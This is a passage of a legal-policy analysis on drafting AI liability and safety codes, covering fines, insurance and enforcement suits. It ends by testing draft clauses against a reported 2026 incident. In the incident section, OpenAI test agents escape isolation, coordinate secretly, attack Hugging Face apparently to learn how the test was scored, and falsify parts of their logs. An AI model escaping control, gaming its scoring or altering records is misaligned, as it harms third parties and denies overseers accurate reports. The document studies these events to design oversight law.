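Frequent changes to the code also complicate lawsuits. If breaching it proves fault, the court must know which version applied when the developer acted. The regulator should therefore number and date each version and keep the old ones public. A victim should still be able to argue that a careful developer would have taken a precaution before the code required it.

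#### Capture by industry

Every revision gives companies another chance to weaken a rule. A large developer can send lawyers to a consultation every month, but a charity for bereaved families probably can't. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards, and for audits to be compulsory and independent (ARI, 2026).

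Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The July FRONTIER Act does more to keep verifiers independent of the AI industry. It requires licences, disclosure of funding and yearly reports to Congress on verifiers' independence.

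A statute can make capture harder by requiring the regulator to publish its evidence and records of its meetings with companies, and by paying a few consumer and safety groups to take part in reviews. It can also make rules slightly harder to loosen than to tighten, for example by requiring a written opinion from independent scientists before the regulator removes a test. Removal should not be too difficult, though, because a test that no longer finds anything wastes experts' time.

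#### Shortage of expert staff

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text creates the new regulator in a single line of its definitions section. The text then gives the regulator a long list of rules to write, several of them within 180 days. The bill's review dates will have little effect if the office has too few people to meet them. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly expects approval before release to work only as well as CAISI's capacity allows.

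Suppose five developers each release six frontier models a year, and one team needs six weeks to assess a model. A team can assess about eight models a year, so the regulator needs four teams for the 30 models. With only two teams, 14 models would go unassessed each year. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, those models would wait in a growing queue, and companies would press the regulator to approve them with less testing. If the law instead allowed release unless the government objected, they would reach the public without government testing.

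The statute should therefore specify a source of funding as well as a list of duties. A levy on frontier developers could rise with the number of models they submit. Assessing models in order of risk would also help, since a small update may need only a day's work. Exempting the regulator from ordinary civil service pay limits would be unpopular but may be the only way to hire people AI companies also want.

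### Overseeing deployers

The four proposals concentrate on frontier developers. The July FRONTIER Act expressly leaves states free to regulate the use and deployment of AI and to protect children, but it creates no system for doing so. A federal evaluator might therefore know a lot about the model behind a clinic's chatbot but nothing about how the clinic uses it.

Deployers, such as clinics, need a different kind of oversight because there are too many of them for a regulator to put an evaluator in each one. A regulator can instead collect short reports from thousands of deployers and look for patterns. For example, three reports of the same dangerous advice in a month could automatically trigger a review and a warning to every clinic using the model.

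Health, banking and education regulators already inspect many deployers and understand their work better than an AI regulator would. They could set and revise the rules for their own fields, while the AI regulator supplied tests and warned them about faults in particular models. The statute should require the AI regulator and the field regulators to share incident reports with each other. Otherwise, a health regulator may blame a clinic for a model fault that the AI regulator has already seen elsewhere.

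A deployer's own checks also go out of date when the developer updates the model. A clinic that tested a chatbot in January might not know that its answers about children's doses changed in March. The code could require developers to announce material changes at least 14 days in advance, except for urgent security repairs, and deployers to repeat their most important checks. A small clinic cannot run hundreds of tests, so its regulator could provide a standard set of 20 questions with known safe answers.

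Rules for deployers should change less often than rules for frontier developers. A village clinic has no compliance department and will miss some changes if the rules are revised every month. Its regulator could combine routine changes into one annual update and send only urgent warnings in between.

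## Enforcing the code and making sure victims are paid

If a company breaks the code, a regulator, a public prosecutor, a consumer authority or its victims may be able to act. They have different powers, and much of the money they recover never reaches the people the company harmed.

| Who acts | How they get evidence | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Incident reports, inspections, demands for documents | Orders to fix a fault, fines, sometimes a block on release |
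| Public prosecutor, such as a US state's attorney general | Subpoenas, even before a lawsuit | Court orders, civil penalties, return of money, surrender of profits |
| Consumer authority | Investigations and public complaints | Recalls, refunds, an end to unfair practices |
| One victim | Disclosure, usually after suing | Compensation for their own loss |
| A class of victims, or a group acting for them | Disclosure, usually after suing | Compensation for many people, or an order to stop |

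A statute can rely on a single enforcer. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties. This protects companies from several lawsuits over one breach, but if the attorney general is too busy to act, no one else can seek penalties. The EU allows wider enforcement by letting approved consumer organisations sue over breaches of the AI Act.

### Two lawsuits under California's consumer law

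California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the attack, so Bonta used older laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also relies on *public nuisance* law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

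Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

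The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the return of money or property OpenAI wrongly obtained, and the surrender of profits from the violations. As of early December, the court had not ruled.

The deception claim looks stronger, because a court can compare OpenAI's public statements with its conduct. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. A California court used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against an opioid maker in 2021. OpenAI could argue that the attack ended in July, while the state says continued testing threatens any computer connected to the internet.

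Even if the state wins, Hugging Face may receive little. Restitution returns what a defendant took, and OpenAI did not take the money Hugging Face spent investigating and repairing its systems. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim for damages to recover that money.

The case also shows the limits of a prosecutor's power to get evidence. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced the subpoena in late September. Bonta's complaint says OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A code could impose a daily fine on a company until it answers a subpoena properly.

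#### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, not damages. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the order would stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

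Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

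No company had filed a response by 13 November, and the court had not ruled.

A private group can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna, so the nonprofits may well be able to bring their case.

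Winning the order will be much harder. No California statute prohibits building an AI system that improves itself, and a judge will hesitate to halt an industry on the ground that its work is "unfair". A judge would be more likely to grant a narrower request, such as a ban on testing an AI system's hacking skills until an outside expert has approved the test environment.

A lawsuit may affect a company before any ruling. In September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe*. The request was still pending in mid-November, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, since OpenAI was under pressure from many sources by then.

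The word "unlawful" in California's Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue under it for breaches of other statutes. If a Californian safety code made the attorney general responsible for enforcement but did not mention this law, a company's competitors and customers might still sue over breaches that cost them money. The code should therefore expressly allow or rule out such lawsuits.

### How large a fine should be

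A fine deters a breach if the company expects it to cost more than the breach gains. If a breach gains *G* and the regulator catches a share *p* of breaches, the fine must exceed

G / p.

Suppose a company saves $2 million by leaving out a monitoring system that the code requires, and the regulator catches one such breach in ten. The fine must be more than $20 million to make the breach unprofitable. A maximum of $1 million, like California's, would be too low even if the regulator caught every breach.

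The table compares a fixed maximum with a share of turnover.

| Company | Fixed maximum of $1 million | 3% of turnover | The higher of 3% and $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion in yearly revenue | $1 million | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $20 million in yearly revenue | $1 million | $600,000 | $15 million |
| No revenue, $5 billion from investors | $1 million | $0 | $15 million |

The largest company earns $1 million in about ten minutes and could gain much more than $2 million from a breach. If releasing a model early, without the required tests, brought in an extra $100 million of profit, a regulator that caught one breach in ten would need a fine above $1 billion to make the breach unprofitable. Only a fine set as a share of turnover could be that large.

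A fine set as a percentage of turnover could be close to zero for a laboratory with no products on sale, so the statute also needs a fixed amount. But charging whichever figure is higher could cost a small company three-quarters of its yearly revenue. For most of its fines, the EU AI Act applies the lower figure to small and medium-sized companies. A drafter could do the same, except for companies that train frontier models. The percentage should apply to the worldwide turnover of the whole corporate group, or a company could reduce its fines by putting its risky work in a subsidiary with no sales.

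When a law sets a penalty for each violation, the total depends on how the court counts violations. Counting each of OpenAI's 80 incidents once against both defendants would bring the total to only $400,000, while counting every misleading message to the public could bring it far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. A code should define a violation, for example as each day a company runs a model without a required safeguard.

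The maximum fine should apply only to the worst breaches, since a company that files a report a day late does not deserve a $1.5 billion fine. The regulator could start from the company's gain and the chance of detection, then adjust for the harm and for any prompt repair. The fine should be far higher for a hidden incident than for a reported one. If a reported incident leads to a $5 million fine and the regulator discovers one hidden incident in five, the fine for hiding one must exceed $25 million.

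### When the company cannot pay

Fines and damages have little effect on a company that cannot pay them. In the earlier example, a solvent developer would spend $2 million a year to cut the chance of a $500 million disaster from 1% to 0.4%. But if the company can lose at most $100 million, the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $0.6 million, from $1 million to $0.4 million, so it will not spend the $2 million.

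Under strict liability, a company with assets of *y* million dollars would buy the system only if

0.006y > 2,

which means assets of more than about $333 million. Negligence would not persuade the smaller company either. If it left the system out and courts always noticed, it would still expect to pay only $1 million in damages.

#### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Investors once valued the company at over $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families had sued, alleging that their teenage children killed or harmed themselves after using the service.

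Character.AI blamed its Chapter 11 filing on high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits were therefore only part of the reason, and the company might have failed without them.

Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that Character.AI has more than $50 million in debts. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it was seeking to sell all or substantially all of its assets. The winning bid for the platform in early December was just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). That will not cover the company's debts unless it has substantial other assets.

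If a chatbot company goes bankrupt, a family with an unsettled claim against it would normally be paid after its secured lenders and the lawyers and advisers who run the bankruptcy. A buyer usually takes the business free of old claims, so the chatbot can keep operating while the families share whatever money is left. The families may recover more from the company's insurer or from another defendant with more money.

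A national legislature could change this order by ranking claims for death and injury ahead of ordinary debts. Lenders would object, and might charge AI companies more, but they can examine a borrower's safety record before they lend. Fines should rank behind all victims' claims, so that the state does not compete with victims for payment. An American state would have less freedom to make these changes because federal law governs bankruptcy in the United States.

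### What insurers cover

Many ordinary business insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent AI". A clinic with such a policy may be covered if its chatbot injures a patient, but it may first have to argue with its insurer over wording that predates chatbots.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly, which removes doubt about whether their policies cover it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses caused by faulty AI tools. A deployer may therefore be able to buy cover for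 everyday errors, but its existing policy may not provide it.

Catastrophes are much harder to insure. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that its insurance may not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The settlement is firmer evidence of a gap in cover, since it involved no catastrophe.

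Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and a single fault could produce claims from all of them in one week. Insurers also have few past AI losses to base premiums on.

### Ways to guarantee payment

A statute can require insurance or a minimum amount of capital, create an industry fund, or have the state pay for losses above a certain level. All four can compensate victims, but they affect the developer's precautions differently. The table uses the example of the developer that has $100 million of its own and causes a $500 million disaster. It assumes that insurance premiums equal the expected loss and that the fund has ten members, and it ignores running costs.

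| Arrangement | What the developer saves by buying the $2 million system | Does it buy? | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.6 million | No | $100 million |
| Compulsory insurance, priced by precautions | $3 million | Yes | $500 million |
| Compulsory insurance, same price for all | $0.6 million | No | $500 million |
| Minimum capital of $500 million | $3 million | Yes | $500 million |
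| Industry fund with equal levies | $0.84 million | No | $500 million |
| State pays everything above $100 million | $0.6 million | No | $500 million |

#### Compulsory insurance

If the insurer covers the $400 million that the developer cannot pay, the fair premium is $4 million without the monitoring system and $1.6 million with it. The lower premium saves the developer $2.4 million, on top of the $0.6 million it saves on its own losses. Insurance must be compulsory because the developer has little reason to insure against losses it could escape through bankruptcy.

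This works only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that insurers increasingly judge nuclear operators by their wider governance, not only by whether they meet the legal minimum. AI insurers could do the same if the code gave them access to test results and incident reports.

The policy must also cover claims made after the developer fails, because many liability policies cover only claims made while they are in force, and a bankrupt developer stops paying premiums. A clause might read: "The policy shall cover claims made within ten years of the harm, and a victim may claim directly from the insurer if the developer is insolvent."

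#### Minimum capital

A company with $500 million at stake has the right incentive even if no insurer understands its technology. But keeping an extra $400 million in safe assets would cost the company $16 million a year if it could have earned four percentage points more elsewhere. That is ten times the fair insurance premium for a careful developer. Many small developers could not raise the money, so a capital requirement suits frontier developers better than start-ups that build customer service chatbots. The regulator would also have to stop owners from withdrawing the capital when a disaster looked likely.

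#### An industry fund

A fund can pay victims when nobody can identify the developer, or when the developer is abroad or has closed. This would help people harmed by a model whose weights have spread across the internet. The fund's weakness is that careful companies pay for harm caused by careless ones. In the example, the monitoring system reduces the fund's expected payments by $2.4 million, but the developer's own levy falls by only $240,000. The fund should charge riskier companies more and reclaim money from a developer that broke the code.

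India's Public Liability Insurance Act 1991, passed after the Bhopal gas disaster, requires businesses that handle hazardous substances to buy insurance and to pay an additional sum, up to the amount of the premium, into a relief fund. Victims do not have to prove fault. But the Act originally set the relief for a death at only 25,000 rupees, so a drafter who borrows this model should choose realistic amounts and adjust them for inflation.

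#### State backing above a cap

American nuclear law covers accident damages in layers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an operator carries about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability there and commits Congress to consider further help, but does not guarantee that victims will receive the rest.

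Kierans and colleagues say the cap ensures quick compensation but does not limit the damage an accident can do. They suggest that liability caps could also encourage AI developers to accept strict safety certification. A low cap would be risky, because a developer whose liability stops at $100 million has the same reason to skip the $2 million system as one that owns only $100 million.

For frontier AI, a drafter could require each developer to insure against the first $500 million of harm and to contribute up to $2 billion if any developer's model, including its own, causes a larger loss. With five developers, the pool could provide up to $10 billion. The developers would have a reason to watch one another's safety practices, although regulators would need to make sure they did not also agree on prices. An AI disaster might ruin investors' confidence in all five developers at once, so the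 developers should set aside part of the money in advance.

The state could pay victims for losses above that level and then recover what it can from a developer that broke the code. It should charge developers a yearly fee for this guarantee, because free protection would subsidize the companies that create the risk. No fee could cover the worst disasters, and a government that guaranteed full payment might be unable to keep its word. For such disasters, the code has to rely on tests and on the power to stop a release.

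## Testing the draft against a real incident

A draft can contain all the right parts and still fail in its first real case, because clauses that look sensible on their own may not work together. A drafter can find many of these faults in advance by taking an incident that nobody had in mind when writing the draft and working through it in order:

1. Fix the facts, and mark any that nobody knows yet.
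2. Find the duty that the company broke.
3. Find who owed that duty.
4. Check that the victim may claim.
5. Check that the loss counts.
6. Ask how the victim would prove the claim.
7. Ask who would pay.
8. Ask which rule would change afterwards.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a hard test for the draft because Hugging Face was not a consumer of the system that attacked it, and the harm arose during testing. Much of the loss may also be purely economic, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property.

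### The facts

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, though no human had told them to. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

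The agents accessed some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists, and found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. The disclosure doesn't state the size of the loss, so this test uses an assumed figure of $3 million.

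OpenAI accepts that the incident "should never have occurred". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had not applied the safeguards it uses in its public products or run its monitor for the reasoning that models write down as they work. The current version of that monitor would have alerted OpenAI's security team more than a day before the break-in.

There were earlier signs too. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. After an outage in early July, the security team made repairs and testing resumed, but the people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant.

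### Three invented drafts

Suppose one of these drafts had been law in July:

- *Consumer product liability*: "A consumer may recover from the maker of a defective AI product for injury or damage to property caused by the defect."
- *Strict liability to third parties*: "A developer is liable for injury or loss that its model causes to a third party through an act that neither the developer nor the user intended, whether or not the developer took reasonable care."
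- *Safety code with protection*: "Before releasing a model, a developer shall test it for dangerous capabilities and install safeguards. A developer shall report any incident that causes death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage. A developer that an auditor has found to comply with this code is not liable for harm caused by its models."

| Check | Consumer product liability | Strict liability to third parties | Safety code with protection |
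|---|---|---|---|
| Duty broken | None, because OpenAI supplied no product | None needed | None, because the duties begin at release |
| Who owed it | Nobody | OpenAI is liable as the developer | Nobody |
| Can Hugging Face claim? | No, it is not a consumer | Yes | Only in ordinary negligence, which the protection blocks |
| Does the loss count? | Mostly not | Uncertain | Irrelevant once the protection applies |
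| What it must prove | A defect and its effects | That OpenAI's agents caused the loss | That the protection does not apply |
| Who bears the $3 million | Hugging Face | OpenAI, if the loss counts | Hugging Face |
| Rule that changes afterwards | None | None | None, because nobody has to report or review anything |

### Repairing the consumer draft

The words "consumer", "product" and "damage to property" each make a claim harder for Hugging Face. The model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part, but the company was running it internally. As Ramakrishnan explains, American product liability law covers only products sold or otherwise distributed, so it does not cover a model that its developer is using internally.

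The drafter could define internal testing as a form of distribution, but Ramakrishnan warns against broadening the term. Product liability normally extends to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a wider definition could make a hobbyist who shares a free model liable for its defects. It is safer to leave the product rules unchanged and add a separate claim: "Any person, including a company, may recover from a developer for loss caused by its failure to take reasonable care in training, testing, storing, using or releasing a model."

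### Repairing the strict liability draft

OpenAI could argue that the phrase "an act that neither the developer nor the user intended" doesn't cover the incident, because it intended the hacking and was mistaken only about the target. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* observes that the models had instructions to hack, but not to "leave the building". A court would probably reject that argument, but the drafter can rule it out by writing "an act against that third party that neither the developer nor the user intended".

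The undefined word "loss" is a bigger problem. American negligence law generally does not allow claims for purely economic loss unless the parties have a special relationship. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts talking about the markets. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's tips cannot sue the trader. Ramakrishnan thinks the law should treat an AI agent that defrauds people differently, but current doctrine does not make that distinction.

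Judges accustomed to this rule might read "loss" in the statute just as narrowly. Hugging Face could argue that the machines it had to rebuild were damaged property. That argument is weaker for the cost of investigating and for data that the agents copied but left in place.

Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes applying the existing American rule of strict liability for ultrahazardous activities to advanced AI. Hugging Face would then not have to prove carelessness, but the rule normally covers only physical harm, so the same difficulty would remain.

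A definition can solve this: "Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating, stopping and repairing a model's unauthorised access to the claimant's computer systems or accounts, and income lost while they were out of use." The words "the claimant's" limit the number of claims. Without them, users who replaced their access tokens as a precaution, as Hugging Face recommended, could claim for their time. If a million users each claimed $5, the total would exceed the company's own assumed loss.

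Ramakrishnan suggests another limit, a duty of care to prevent agents from doing anything that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. Breaking into a company's servers clearly meets that test. A drafter could use the same test to keep ordinary business losses, such as those from a poor sales forecast, out of the strict liability clause.

#### Finding out whom to sue

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible. It found out only after OpenAI traced the activity to its own test. Under the second draft, OpenAI would have known that it would have to pay if it came forward. Ramakrishnan warns that strict liability gives companies more reason to avoid creating evidence that their products cause harm.

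If victims could identify a developer that stayed silent in only one case out of five, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $12 million, on top of the $3 million in damages, for silence to cost more on average than disclosure. The draft therefore needs a duty to notify, with a serious penalty for breaching it: "Within 24 hours of having reason to believe that its model has entered a system without permission, a developer shall notify the system's owner."

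The owner may still prefer not to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies then worked together on the investigation. California relied on nuisance law in its suit over the incident, but a regulator should be able to act without relying on that law or waiting for the victim.

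### Repairing the safety code

The third draft would have left Hugging Face worse off than no code at all. Since the research model was never going to be released, the code would have imposed no safety duties on OpenAI's work with it. An auditor could honestly have reported that OpenAI complied, and the protection clause would have blocked any negligence claim.

The words "before releasing a model" cause this gap. A better clause would read: "These duties apply from the start of training, including to models that the developer never releases. A developer that tests a model's ability to attack computer systems shall isolate the test, monitor the agents throughout and be able to stop them at once." OpenAI would have broken the duty to monitor by leaving its monitor off.

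#### The reporting clause

The draft's reporting clause would not have required a report of this incident, and California's SB 53 did not require one either. At a state hearing in August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

KQED gives another reason, that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) read the exclusion as covering only evaluations designed to make the model deceive its developer. Their reading fits the text better, and it would not exclude OpenAI's evaluation, which tested hacking. The incident would still have to meet the law's requirements of deception and increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a regulator often needs the report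 to find out whether such conditions are met.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI's proposed trigger covers behaviour that might get past another organisation's defences "and compromise the third party's confidential information". Because the trigger requires both, it might not cover an agent that broke into a hospital and shut down its computers without reading any files. The drafter should add "or disrupt its systems".

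The trigger also determines how early the warning comes. OpenAI's wording would probably have required a report on 9 July at the earliest, when an agent took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. A duty to report any escape from a test environment could have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

A clause might read: "A developer shall report within 72 hours if a model gains access to the internet, another system or another agent without permission, whether or not it causes harm." Developers could summarise blocked attempts once a month to avoid flooding the regulator with reports.

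The incident report must also contain useful information. SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a simple notice at first and fuller details after the emergency, and giving officials the power to investigate.

#### The protection clause

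The simplest repair is to delete the protection and treat compliance as evidence of care. If legislators keep it, the earlier clause ending protection 14 days after a "credible warning" might fail here, because it does not specify whose knowledge counts. OpenAI could argue that a team's observations in May were not a warning, or that they never reached the people in charge.

A stronger version would read: "This protection does not cover harm from a danger that any of the developer's research, safety or security staff had observed at least 14 days earlier, unless the developer had taken reasonable steps against it." OpenAI would then have to show that its repairs in early July were reasonable. The clause would also give managers a reason to make sure they hear about such observations.

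Protection that depends on an audit should not begin until there are rules about who may audit. In September 2026, California passed AB 1405, which requires a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A drafter who relied on such a registry would have to postpone the protection until the registry opened.

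#### The missing review clause

OpenAI changed its rules after the incident. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These are good rules, but they bind only OpenAI, which can drop them.

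The third draft has no provision for requiring all companies to apply what one company learns from an incident. A clause to fix this might read: "Within 60 days of a serious incident report, the Authority shall decide whether to require other developers to adopt the measures taken in response, and shall publish its reasons."

### Repairing the rules on proof

Hugging Face would find its case unusually easy to prove because OpenAI has published much of the evidence. A drafter should assume that the next developer won't publish any.

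The circumstances of an incident can be part of the proof of fault. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, compares such cases to a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from that fact alone, without examining the car's data. Ramakrishnan similarly proposes that when a model does something close to a crime, a negligence claim should be allowed to go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A statute could read: "If a model enters a third party's system without permission, the court shall presume that the developer failed to take reasonable care, unless the developer proves otherwise."

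The developer's logs may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. A rule against deleting records would not cover this, because an altered log still exists. The drafter should add: "A developer shall store logs where its models cannot change them, and a court shall treat an altered part of a log as missing."

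A victim also cannot count on an independent investigation. OpenAI invited the three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, who worked for six days. OpenAI set the period they examined and could redact non-public information. They stand by their findings and took no payment, although they accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. They also admit that, when editing, they took into account the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in.

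A regulator should be able to appoint the investigators and guarantee their access to logs, staff and the model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so the statute should pause the victim's deadline for suing until the investigators report.

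### Changing the facts

A repaired draft needs to be tested again on different facts, or it may fit only one incident. Suppose a start-up with $500,000 in assets had caused the same $3 million loss. Even if every clause worked, Hugging Face would recover only a sixth of its loss unless the draft also required insurance.

The incident also had smaller victims. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had used four accounts on four other services, two of them without changing anything. The repaired definition of loss would cover the cost of checking those accounts, but few owners would sue over a few hours' work. Notification and a regulator's fine matter more to these owners than a right to damages.

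The drafter should also test the draft on a careful developer whose monitor stops an escaped agent after five minutes. Under strict liability, the developer would still pay for any harm the agent did in that time, which should be very little. Under the repaired code, it could use its monitoring records to rebut the presumption of carelessness. If the draft treated this developer as harshly as one that had ignored warnings for six weeks, the penalties would need adjusting.

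### Warning signs in a draft

Many drafting faults leave traces in the wording, so a drafter can search for them before choosing an incident.

| Look for | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| "Before release", "deploy" or "place on the market" | The duties miss training, testing and internal use |
| "Consumer", "user" or "individual" in the right to sue | Strangers or companies cannot claim |
| "Liable" with no standard | Courts must guess between negligence and strict liability |
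| "Loss" or "damage" with no definition | Courts may exclude purely economic loss |
| "Incident" defined by deaths or a very large sum | Nobody has to report a near miss |
| "Complies with this code" close to "is not liable" | Protection survives a known incident |
| "Approved auditor" with no start date for approvals | Protection begins before anyone checks the auditors |
| "May review" with no date or triggering event | The code goes out of date |
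| A threshold that the regulator can only raise | Cheaper but equally dangerous models escape the duties |
| A duty to keep records with no consequence in court | Deleting a damaging log costs less than keeping it |
| A fixed maximum fine | The largest companies can afford to break the code |
| "And" or "or" in a list of conditions | One word exempts a company that the drafter meant to cover |
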